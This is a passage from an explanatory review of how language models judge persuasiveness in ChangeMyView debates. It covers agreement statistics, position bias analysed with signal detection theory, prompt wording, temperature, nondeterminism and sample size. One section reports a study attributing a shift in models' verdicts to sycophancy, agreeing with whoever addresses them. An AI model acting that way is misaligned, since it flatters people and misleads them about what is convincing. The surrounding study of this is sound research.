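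The researchers compared these answers with the deltas using Cohen's kappa. The values ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. By a common rule of thumb, anything up to 0.2 is only "slight" agreement.

Kappa has a simple relationship to accuracy in this data set because exactly half the replies earned a delta. Its general formula is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement, here the model's accuracy, and c is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the model says "yes" to a share q of all replies. If its answers had nothing to do with the deltas, it would agree with a "yes" label in ½ × q of cases and with a "no" label in ½ × (1 − q). These add up to ½ whatever q is, so c = ½ and

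κ = (a − ½) / ½ = 2a − 1

Solving for accuracy gives a = (1 + κ) / 2. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which corresponds to an accuracy of 58.9%. GPT-4o-mini's kappa of 0.079 corresponds to 54.0%. These accuracies match the total error rates that Chen and colleagues report, which range from 41.1% to 46.1%.

This figure can reasonably be compared with pairwise scores, even though the models gave yes-or-no answers. A researcher could turn those answers into choices by picking whichever reply got a "yes" and tossing a coin when both got the same answer. A pair would earn one point if only the winner got a "yes", half a point on average if the answers were the same, and no points if only the loser did. If t is the share of winning replies that got a "yes" and f is the share of losing replies that did, the average score is (1 + t − f) / 2, which is also the accuracy of the original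 yes-or-no answers. GPT-5.5 would therefore pick the winner in about 59% of pairs. A rating from 1 to 10 might do somewhat better, because it would separate some of the replies that a yes-or-no answer leaves tied.

So GPT-5.5 scored close to what much older models had scored in the tests by Labruna and colleagues that included the post. The two sets of pairs differ, though. The rebuilt pairs might be easier because their losing replies weren't matched to the winners for vocabulary, but their labels may also be noisier. GPT-5.5 was the best of the eight models, so later ones may do better, but it beat GPT-4o-mini by only 5 points.

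Chen and colleagues also sorted the posts by whether they made a claim of fact, a value judgement or a policy proposal. Agreement with the deltas was about the same for all three. This suggests that the type of claim doesn't explain why some discussions are harder to predict. The subject could still matter, as the differences above indicate, because people can argue about facts, values or policies in any of those four areas.

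The eight models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. The models therefore seem to use some of the same criteria for what is convincing, and the posters don't use these criteria. That would limit the benefit of combining the models, because a vote among them can't correct a mistake that they all make.

Forecasting a delta partway through a discussion has also proved difficult. Freeborn and colleagues cut ChangeMyView conversations off at a random point and asked two sizes of Llama 3.1 how likely the poster was to change their mind. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none), so lower is better. The smaller model scored 0.282 and the larger one 0.312, both worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting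 50% would score.

The researchers then used a small amount of labelled data to rescale the forecasts, which brought both scores down to about 0.24. That was still slightly worse than using the overall rate of deltas as the forecast for every conversation. The models had trouble predicting the outcome even though they were given part of the real exchange, in some cases including replies from the poster.

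### Why one judge did far better

The standout result is from *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models persuade simulated people. Before using DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, the researchers had it score real ChangeMyView conversations on a 9-point scale. One of its scores, for "persuasion effect", separated the conversations that earned a delta from those that didn't with an AUC of 96.0%.

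AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. AUC is a kind of pairwise accuracy, and for a judge that answers only yes or no, it equals the (1 + t − f) / 2 above. GPT-5.5's result in the study by Chen and colleagues corresponds to an AUC of 58.9%. The gap between 59 and 96 is therefore not due to different units, although the 9-point scale may have added a little to it by producing fewer ties.

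Most of the difference probably comes from what the judge could read. Its instructions were to assess the effect "by analysing User A's responses throughout the conversation", and User A is the original poster. Because posters must explain their deltas, a successful conversation will often contain a sentence such as "I hadn't thought of that, you've changed my mind." Recognising such a sentence is a reading-comprehension task, whereas the judges in the other studies had to work out how the poster would react from the challenger's words, with or without the original post.

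A second experiment by Han and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed the poster's final turn from each conversation, had a model playing the poster write a replacement, and ran the judge again. Most of the advantage disappeared, with the AUC falling to 60.5%, close to the accuracies on Winning Arguments. It rose to 66.9% when the model playing the poster also had a profile based on the real person's Reddit activity and writing style. That gain makes sense because the profile supplies information about the reader that the argument doesn't contain. The comparison is imperfect because the judge could still see the poster's earlier turns, and a badly written replacement could have misled it.

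The sample may also have helped. Han and colleagues kept only discussions with at least five good-quality exchanges between the poster and other users. AUC also compares conversations from different threads, so a model could use easy clues such as a subject on which posters often change their minds. The matching in Winning Arguments removes such clues.

These differences may explain why another of the judge's scores, for the general quality of the challenger's arguments, had an AUC of 76.6%. For this score, the judge was instructed to focus on the challenger and not to rely mainly on whether the poster changed their mind. This score is the closest in the study to an ordinary judgement of persuasiveness, and its AUC is still well above 60%. However, the judge was also given the poster's responses, which may have influenced the score. The length of a conversation also helps predict whether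 the poster changed their mind, as it did for the 2016 classifiers that used challengers' full series of comments.

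## How do the order of the replies and the wording of the question change the answer?

Swapping two replies can change a model's answer in about half of all pairs, and rewording the question can turn a model that accepts most arguments into one that rejects most of them. These changes affect how well the model distinguishes winning replies from losing ones much less.

### How often order decides the answer

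Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a text because of its position in the prompt. Labruna and colleagues measured it by running their direct-comparison prompt on the 807 test pairs three times. They put the winning reply first in every pair in one run, second in every pair in the next, and in a random position in the last. A judge with no position bias would score about the same each time.

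| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning reply first | 31 | 31 | 38 | 35 |
| Winning reply second | 82 | 85 | 78 | 84 |
| Random order | 56 | 58 | 58 | 60 |

All four models strongly preferred whichever reply came second, so they did much worse than guessing when the winning reply came first.

Subtracting the first row from the second gives the minimum share of pairs on which each model's answer changed with the order. Gemma was right on 85.1% of pairs when the winner came second but only 31.4% when it came first. So on at least 53.8% of pairs, it was right only when the winner came second, which means it chose the second message both times. The true share of changed answers could be higher, because any pairs on which Gemma chose the first message both times would reduce the difference between the rows. The minimum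 is 51% for Llama, 49% for Gemini 2.0 and 41% for Gemini 1.5.

This does not show in the random-order scores. Each is within a point of the average of the two scores above it, so a reader who saw only the last row would learn that the models did slightly better than chance, but not why.

### Separating bias from sensitivity

A model may score low in random order because it cannot tell the replies apart, or because it can but its bias towards one position outweighs the difference between them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, can separate these two explanations.

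*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) applies the theory to people looking for a faint pattern. Each person gets a noisy impression and answers "yes" if it is stronger than some cutoff. Someone who lowers their cutoff will report more of the real patterns, but also more patterns that aren't there. Their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a pattern from a blank screen, stays the same.

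In a pairwise test, the model can be thought of as having a noisy impression of how much better the second reply is than the first. Suppose this impression averages s when the second reply won and −s when it lost, and that the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Position bias adds a constant, b, in favour of the second reply. The model chooses the second reply whenever the total is above zero, so:

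P(chooses second reply when it won) = Φ(b + s)

P(chooses second reply when it lost) = Φ(b − s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Llama chose the second reply 81.67% of the time when it had won. When the first reply had won, Llama was right 30.70% of the time, so it chose the second reply in the other 69.30%. A table of the normal distribution converts these shares into two equations:

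b + s = 0.903

b − s = 0.504

The solution is b = 0.70 and s = 0.20, so the bias was 3.5 times the sensitivity. Without the bias, Llama would be right in Φ(0.20), or about 58%, of pairs. It scored 55.8% when the order of the replies was random.

Position bias was therefore large, but even without it the models would have had little ability to tell the replies apart. The same calculation gives unbiased scores of about 61% for Gemma, 59% for Gemini 1.5 and 62% for Gemini 2.0, which are one to three points above their scores in random order. A better judge would lose more to position bias. One that would score 84% without bias would lose over five points if its bias were as strong as Llama's.

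These estimates depend only slightly on the assumed shape of the noise. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting LLM judges for order effects, discusses Bradley–Terry models, which estimate each text's strength from the comparisons it wins and can include a term for display order. These models use a logistic curve instead of the normal one. For Llama, the logistic curve also gives an unbiased score of about 58%.

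### From single replies to pairs

The same theory helps compare yes-or-no tests with pairwise ones. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study by Chen and colleagues, judged about 58.9% of replies correctly when it saw them one at a time. It should do a little better when comparing two replies directly.

Let d′ ("d-prime") be the distance between the average impressions that winning and losing replies make on the model, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A model that judges single replies does best with a cutoff halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d′/2 from the cutoff, so with equal numbers of winners and losers:

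accuracy on single replies = Φ(d′/2)

In a pair, the model compares two impressions that are a full d′ apart on average. Each impression has its own noise, which makes the noise in the difference √2 times as large, so:

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

The s in the previous calculation is d′/√2. GPT-5.5 was 58.9% accurate on single replies, so d′/2 = 0.225 and d′ = 0.45. Its accuracy on pairs would be Φ(0.45/1.414) = Φ(0.318), or roughly 62%. At d′ = 1, the level that Lesmes and colleagues use to define a threshold, accuracy would be 69% on single replies and 76% on pairs.

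The earlier conversion settled every pair with two identical answers by coin toss and put GPT-5.5 at 59%. Using the model's impressions to settle those pairs instead adds three points.

This estimate assumes that the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, that their noise is independent, that the yes-or-no cutoff is in the best place, and that the model has no position bias. But GPT-5.5 answered yes too often, so its cutoff was not in the best place and its d′ was probably a little above 0.45. The noise is also unlikely to be independent, because both replies answer the same post. If a model rates every reply to a certain post as convincing, its yes-or-no answers become less accurate, but its comparisons don't, because both replies are affected equally. The misplaced cutoff and the shared noise would both push accuracy on pairs above 62%, while position bias would push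 it down.

### Which position models favour

The preference for the second reply does not always hold. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and adjusted the summaries to similar lengths. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose a different summary after the order was swapped in 24% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

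The layout also affected which position the judges favoured. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first both times in 52% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 1%. With the article below them, the figures were 7% and 26%. The judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

In tests that show the original post alongside the replies, moving the post from above the replies to below them could reverse the order bias, so a correction worked out for one layout might make the bias worse in another. The post's position can't explain the results of Labruna and colleagues, whose prompt contained only the two messages.

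Position bias also varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares three of them on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders in 795 cases, and in 794 of them it chose the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in only 106 cases, and its preference for the second position was much weaker (68 of 106).

Position bias seems to be strongest when the two answers are similar in quality, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports. Zarei and colleagues likewise suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. Similar wording alone doesn't seem to cause the bias, since the pairs on which their judges contradicted themselves were only negligibly more alike than the rest. Pairs from Winning Arguments are probably close comparisons for a language model,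 because its impressions of winners and losers differ so little.

### Remedies for position bias

Randomizing the order of the messages is the simplest remedy and the minimum a test needs, but it doesn't make any individual answer more reliable. The order matters when researchers use an LLM to judge new texts. Llama chose the second message in about 75% of all pairs, so if a company always placed its own model's arguments second, they would appear to win about three quarters of the time against equally good rivals.

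A more thorough approach is to ask about each pair in both orders and count only the answers that agree. The scores above only put limits on what this would have achieved. If Llama never chose whichever message came first in both orders, it was right in both orders on 30.7% of pairs and wrong in both on 18.3%. Its answers would then agree on 49% of pairs, and 63% of those would be right. If it sometimes chose whichever message came first in both orders, fewer pairs would count, but its accuracy on them would be higher. Across the four models, the minimum accuracy on pairs with consistent answers ranges from 63% to 69%, and the maximum share of pairs that would count ranges from 46% to 59%.

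A score that leaves out skipped pairs isn't comparable with one that covers every pair, because the model skipped the pairs it found hardest. Awarding half a point for each skipped pair makes the scores comparable but removes the gain, because the result is the average of the scores from the two orders, which is 56.2% for Llama. To recover the points lost to bias, the researcher needs to know how strongly the model prefers one reply. For example, if the model reports a probability for each answer, and it prefers the second reply weakly in one order and strongly in the other, the researcher can combine the probabilities and choose the reply it strongly preferred.

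Researchers can also let the judge call a tie, but on its own this often made the judges in the study by Zarei and colleagues less consistent. When the judges gave an overall preference, adding an "Equal" option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight cases. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 27% to 39%, largely because the model often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, but mentioning the option changed which summary it chose, and its disagreement in the same layout rose from 53% to 70%.

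The "Equal" option worked better when the judges first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the summaries on one criterion at a time. The analysis and the "Equal" option together cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either. However, the judges called a tie in both orders in more than half of comparisons, and picked the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. The judges became more consistent, but Zarei and colleagues had no human judgements to compare the answers with, so they could not tell whether the judges also became more accurate. In a persuasion test, where every pair has a recorded winner, a judge that mostly answers "Equal" would score close to 50%.

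Labruna and colleagues switched to independent scoring, which has ties as its main difficulty. In the strategy-based method, the models mostly gave ratings between 6 and 8, and Llama never used 3 or 5. A model that used three scores equally often, regardless of quality, would tie a third of its pairs. The strategy-based method makes ties rare by averaging six ratings, but plain scoring produces only one rating per message.

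Breaking ties by rephrasing the messages and scoring them again creates another problem. The first five attempts changed only the wording, the next five strongly changed the style, and later ones made the message neutral and removed any offensive content. By then the model was judging a text that the original poster never read. In the library example, a neutral rewrite might keep the fact that people come in to fill out benefit forms but lose the librarian's personal account of helping them. A coin toss would be less informative in principle, but it would not change the text.

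Independent scoring was also no more accurate than direct comparison. When given only the messages, Gemma and both Gemini models were about two to four points less accurate than with direct comparison in random order. Only Llama improved, by about one point. Labruna and colleagues later got higher accuracy from independent scoring, but only when the models had extra help, such as the original post. Direct comparison was seriously biased, but it let the models weigh one reply against the other, which seems to have helped their accuracy more than the bias hurt it.

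Order can also affect ratings of a single text. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that rate a text by choosing from a list of described scores, and found position bias in all six across four data sets. It proposes repeating the rating with the scores listed in different orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position. Labruna and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 10 without listing descriptions, which may have reduced this problem.

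*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes the same trade-off in experiments on people. Position bias can affect tests that present two items together, while tests that present one item at a time can be affected by a bias towards one of the answers.

### Why paraphrasing did not help

Another idea is to ask the question in several ways and average the results, in the hope that the effects of any particular wording will cancel out. Ziems and colleagues did this by having GPT-3.5 write four paraphrases of each instruction. They left the forum threads unchanged.

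In the trial by Labruna and colleagues, which also paraphrased the messages, the models scored close to chance, 2 to 10 points below their scores on the original messages in random order. The trial used the whole data set, so the two sets of scores come from different selections of pairs, but a drop this large probably has more to do with the paraphrasing. A paraphrase keeps the main point of a message but changes its wording. The two replies in a pair often make similar points, so much of the difference between them may be in the wording.

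The trial doesn't seem to have removed position bias either. Gemini 2.0 had a macro-F1 of 0.36, barely above the 0.33 that a model gets by always giving the same answer. This suggests it still chose one position nearly every time. Averaging only removes errors that differ between prompts, so it can't correct a preference for the second message that biases the answers to every prompt in the same direction.

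### Judging as the poster or as an observer

The wording of a question can also change how readily a model says yes. Chen and colleagues had models judge single replies either as the poster or as an observer predicting the poster's reaction, using prompts that were otherwise nearly identical. Both prompts count a reply as successful if it changes the poster's view enough that the original claim no longer fully represents it, so a substantial adjustment counts.

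Of the eight models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed its answers the most between the two roles. The first two rows of the table below are reported results, and the other rows are derived from them.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | As the poster | As an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong yes (% of all judgements) | 37.6 | 8.6 |
| Wrong no (% of all judgements) | 8.0 | 38.2 |
| Total yes (% of all judgements) | 79.6 | 20.4 |
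| Accuracy (%) | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Calculating d′ requires separate error rates for winning and losing replies. Half the replies won, so wrong noes on 8.0% of all judgements amount to 16.0% of winning replies. In the role of the poster, the model therefore said yes to 84.0% of winning replies and, by the same calculation, to 75.2% of losing ones. The corresponding z-scores are 0.99 and 0.68, and d′ is the difference between them. As an observer, the model said yes to 23.6% of winning replies and 17.2% of losing ones.

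Changing the prompt from poster to observer cut the share of replies the model accepted from 79.6% to 20.4%, while its accuracy fell by only about a point. The two sets of answers matched on 41% of replies. That is about the highest match possible given those acceptance rates, so nearly every reply the model accepted as an observer must also have been one it accepted as the poster. This is consistent with the prompt moving the model's cutoff for accepting a reply while leaving its ranking of the replies mostly intact. GLM-4.7, which rejected most replies even as the poster, gave the same answer under both prompts 90% of the time.

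Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it. The challenger argues directly with a model playing the poster, but not with one playing an observer. People tend to show the opposite pattern, known as the third-person effect, in which they think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

Averaged over the eight models, acceptance fell by 24 to 26 percentage points for replies that used logic or evidence, and by 14 to 20 points for those that didn't. Most of the effect should still disappear in a pairwise choice, because a stricter cutoff applies equally to both replies. Reports of how often a model "changes its mind" about single arguments need to state which role the model was playing, since the two prompts could give very different results.

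The choice of role also affects whose reaction the model is asked to predict. Ziems and colleagues asked, "If you were the original poster, would this reply convince you?" Labruna and colleagues asked about the potential to change "someone's opinion", which could mean anyone's. A delta records one particular poster's reaction, so the observer prompt used by Chen and colleagues matches the answer key most directly. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, at least, did not give better answers with that prompt.

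### Small changes in wording

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's accuracy. In one of their control experiments, Labruna and colleagues had models write a general analysis of a message's persuasiveness and then score it. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the start of the request, Llama's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 58.1%, while Gemma's fell from 61.2% to 57.4%. Both Gemini models improved by 0.6 points. Gemma would therefore appear much better than Llama at recognising persuasion with the first wording, but slightly worse with the second.

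Asking about particular qualities can also make a judge less stable than asking for an overall verdict. Zarei and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which of two summaries was better overall, placing the article last and not allowing ties. Its answers contradicted each other in 46% of comparisons when the summaries were swapped. This rose to 82% when they asked separately about informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency, again without allowing ties. A persuasion test that replaced "more persuasive" with a list of qualities, such as clarity or evidence, might have the same problem.

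The direction of a comparison may also affect the answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment with mathematical comparisons in which words such as "more", "less" and "equal" pulled models' answers towards the word used, even though the questions were logically equivalent. A researcher can easily check whether this happens with persuasion by asking which reply is more persuasive, then which is less persuasive, and seeing whether the model names different replies.

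Some wording choices mainly help to get a usable answer. Ziems and colleagues recommend listing the options on separate lines, putting the instructions after the text, and telling the model that it must choose even if it is uncertain. They found that models tended to hedge without this last instruction. These are sensible defaults, but putting the instructions after the text also changes what is next to each reply, and the results of Zarei and colleagues suggest that this could affect position bias.

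### Rating scales and the choice of prompt

Tests that score each message independently also need a rating scale. A short scale produces more ties, while a long one may require finer distinctions than a model can make. Labruna and colleagues tried three scales with their strategy-based method and averaged the six scores for each message.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
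| Gemma-3-12B | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| o3 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 60.1 |

Both models were most accurate with the 10-point scale, but it produced only 18 more correct judgements than the 5-point scale for Gemma and 10 more for o3. In the main results, o3's accuracy with the same method and a 10-point scale was 60.6%, half a percentage point higher than in this comparison. This difference is nearly half of the scale's apparent benefit for o3. The choice between these scales therefore matters much less than the order of the replies in a direct comparison or the role assigned to the model.

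Researchers can word a prompt in many ways and have to decide which version to report. Labruna and colleagues chose their strategy prompts on the validation pairs. This is much better than choosing on the test pairs, because the winning prompt's test score would then include any luck that helped it win. A prompt that won by luck on the validation pairs is no more likely than any other to be lucky on new pairs.

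The prompt is still zero-shot, but the people who wrote it used several hundred labelled examples to choose it. Someone with a new collection of arguments and no record of who was persuaded couldn't do the same. Their results might be closer to the average that Ziems and colleagues measured over five wordings that nobody had selected for accuracy.

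## What do temperature, seeds and sample size change?

Temperature and seeds affect whether a model gives the same answer when a researcher repeats a question. The number of pairs affects how much the model's score could change if it were tested on other pairs of the same kind. With a few hundred pairs, the choice of pairs usually adds more uncertainty than temperature and seeds do, and repeating the test on the same pairs does little to reduce it.

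### How a model turns scores into an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. "Message 1" and "Message 2" start with the same word, so the choice comes down to the number. If z₁ and z₂ are the scores for "1" and "2", and all other tokens have negligible probabilities, then:

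P(Message 2) = exp(z₂/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T))

T is the temperature. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z₂/T), and writing D for z₂ − z₁, gives:

P(Message 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/T))

Suppose a model slightly favours the librarian's reply, Message 2, with D = 0.4. The second column below shows how often it would choose that reply. The third shows the average accuracy of a model that favours the correct reply in 62% of pairs, always by a margin of 0.4.

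| Temperature | Favoured answer appears (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 62 |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

For a one-token choice, temperature changes how often the answer varies but not which answer the model favours, since D/T always has the same sign as D. Temperature can still lower the score. At temperature 1, the model in the table scores barely better than guessing because random draws often go against its weak preferences. Greedy decoding or a majority vote over many runs would recover those preferences.

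Greedy decoding can hide differences between messages when a model rates each one alone. Suppose a model gives one message a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and gives another a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. Under greedy decoding, both tie at 7. Averaging many ratings at temperature 1 would break the tie without rewriting the messages, giving about 7.45 for the first and 7.30 for the second.

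### Why reasoning changes this

If a model writes an analysis before its answer, temperature also affects the analysis. The chance that the model answers "Message 2" is then an average over all the analyses it might write, weighted by how likely each one is, while greedy decoding produces only one of them.

In the library example, suppose that at temperature 1 the analysis starts with the replies' tone 40% of the time, the job applications and benefit forms 35% of the time, and the poster's claim that everything is online 25% of the time. Starting with tone leads to Message 1, and the other two lead to Message 2, so the model chooses Message 2 in 60% of runs. Under greedy decoding it always starts with tone and chooses Message 1. If a single token decides the opening, the share for Message 2 falls to 54% at temperature 0.5 and 42% at 0.25, so the model's usual answer changes from Message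 2 to Message 1.

This can happen in the strategy-based method of Labruna and colleagues, where an analysis comes before each score. In their prompt, Chen and colleagues asked for the verdict first and the justification second, which avoids the problem unless the model reasons before replying.

### Two meanings of "seed"

A seed is a number that fixes the outcome of a random process, and persuasion studies use seeds for two such processes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes the first, in which the seed controls the random numbers that select tokens. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so this seed does not affect it.

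The second kind of seed selects the test items. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same seed for all fifteen models to test them all on the same claims or scenarios. Changing a sampling seed shows how much a model's answers vary on the same questions, while changing an item seed gives it different questions. Researchers who report using "three seeds" therefore need to specify which kind they changed.

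### Why the same settings can give different answers

Rounding often makes greedy decoding produce different text from the same prompt, although in theory the text should always be the same. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, because each 1,004 would round back down. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which would round to 1,010. A model's scores come from very long sums, so the order of addition can slightly change them.

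The order of addition changes mainly because servers process requests from several users together, in a batch, and the software arranges its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the researcher can't control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a common explanation, that the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

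Long outputs can vary a lot even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature 0 with a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of its work. All 1,000 were identical once the lab made the calculations independent of batch size. A smaller experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in four kinds of batch. Three batches gave the same output as the prompt by itself, and the output from the fourth diverged at token 58.

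Rounding can change which token a model picks only when the top two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A two-word verdict would have ended long before token 58, so rounding should affect it only when the model scores the two options almost equally. A long analysis is more vulnerable because a near-tie could occur at any token, and one different token can change everything after it.

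A fixed sampling seed doesn't guarantee the same answer at higher temperatures either. The random draw stays the same, but the answer changes if rounding moves the probability of "Message 2" from just above the drawn number to just below it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies variation in the probabilities, which can differ even when the final text is the same.

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can prevent most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes output repeatable in SGLang, a program for running language models. The mode also accepts a separate seed for each request, so sampled answers can be repeatable too. It made generation about 34% slower on average.

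None of this helps if the provider changes the model. Labruna and colleagues list one model by a dated name, "o3-2025-04-16", which identifies a fixed version. They also list "gemini-2.0-flash", which has no date or version suffix, so a later user can't be sure of getting the same model. Providers also retire dated versions. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic scheduled the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, after which nobody could use the company's own service to repeat a study of it.

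### Which models still accept these settings?

Some of the strongest models no longer let users choose greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (the last two restrict the choice to the more probable tokens), and some values return an error. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library for calling different models, any temperature other than the default fails on the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Setting the temperature can also cause an error on a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

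Older models allow more control over temperature. Anthropic's November release notes still refer to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets it to 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The request settings listed in an Anthropic software library do not include a seed.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Researchers would see no error, so they could report "temperature 0" in good faith when the setting had no effect.

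Claude Fable 5.2 also determines when and how much to reason before it answers. Users can't turn reasoning off, but they can set an "effort" level that controls how deeply it reasons. The default is high for Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing them at their defaults also compares two effort levels. Reasoning counts towards the limit on output length, so a script that allows only a few tokens for "Message 1" or "Message 2" may get no answer.

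### How stable are persuasion judgements?

Labruna and colleagues used greedy decoding for all five models. They say this made the outputs deterministic, with no variation in scores across repeated runs, but give no figures from such runs. The two Gemini models and o3 ran on Google's and OpenAI's servers, where identical outputs are hard to guarantee. In one part of the paper they describe running Llama on their own machines, but in another they list an outside service for it.

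Some variation may have remained. With the strategy-based method and a 10-point scale, the number of pairs o3 judged correctly differs by four between the main results and the comparison of rating scales. Gemma's number is the same in both.

Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 and ran their main experiment three times with different sampling seeds. They measured stability with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. Kappa ranged from 0.739 to 0.900 for seven of the eight models. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 89.8% of replies. MiniMax-M2.5 was much less stable. Its kappa was 0.438, and it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 58.5% of replies, so the team advises caution about its results.

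At this temperature, even a margin of 0.4 produces the favoured answer 98% of the time, so a one-token choice would rarely change between runs unless the model scored the two answers almost equally. MiniMax's results therefore suggest either that its preferences were very weak on many replies or that its reasoning before the verdict differed from run to run.

Dementaviciute and colleagues tested whether temperature changes how models rank as persuaders. They compared nine methods, mostly at the temperatures used in the original studies. For one method, in which models argue for a subjective claim to a simulated persuadee, they also ran ten models at temperature 0. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the main one, compared with 0.68 for a repeat with unchanged settings. Changing the temperature therefore affected the ranking no more than repeating the test did. Correlations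 over ten models are imprecise, and the repeat runs covered only a fifth of the items, so these figures don't show that temperature 0 made the test more stable.

In the same study, the limit on message length mattered more. A limit of 512 tokens per message made the scores from a debate test unreliable. Removing the limit made them more reliable, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one.

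### How precise is a score on 807 pairs?

Even a model that always repeats its answers has an uncertain score, because another set of pairs might have been easier or harder. This is sampling error. If accuracy is p on n independent pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If researchers drew many samples of pairs and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole population of similar pairs. At 60% accuracy on 807 pairs, the standard error is 0.0172, so the interval is 60% ± 3.4 points, or 56.6% to 63.4%. This is clearly above guessing, but it doesn't show that the model beats a rule with 60% accuracy, such as choosing the longer reply.

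| Number of pairs | 95% interval at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 170, about one of the smaller subject groups | ± 7.4 points |
| 807, the Winning Arguments test pairs | ± 3.4 points |
| 3,016, the pairs rebuilt by Chen and colleagues | ± 1.7 points |
| About 9,200 | ± 1 point |

The formula is for independent pairs, so the interval is too narrow if several pairs come from the same thread. The 3,016 rebuilt pairs, for instance, come from 2,262 posts. Dementaviciute and colleagues account for such overlap by resampling whole groups. In one test, models wrote 1,320 paragraphs about 120 questions, and the team estimated uncertainty by resampling the questions.

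Repeated runs can't replace more pairs. Suppose a model is 60% accurate overall and gives its favoured answer 95% of the time on every pair. Its answers then vary between runs with a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on each pair. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the remaining 0.1925 comes from differences between pairs. With R runs, the variance of the average accuracy is:

(0.1925 + 0.0475/R) / 807

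Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval only from ± 3.4 points to ± 3.0. If greedy decoding gave the same output every time, extra runs wouldn't narrow it at all.

Chen and colleagues' results show the same imbalance. GPT-5.5's verdicts differed between any two runs on at most 7.2% of the 6,032 replies. If each change was equally likely to correct or introduce an error, the model's accuracy would usually move by less than 0.7 percentage points between runs. The sampling error is about ±1.2 points, even before allowing for correlation between replies to the same post.

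### Comparing two methods on the same pairs

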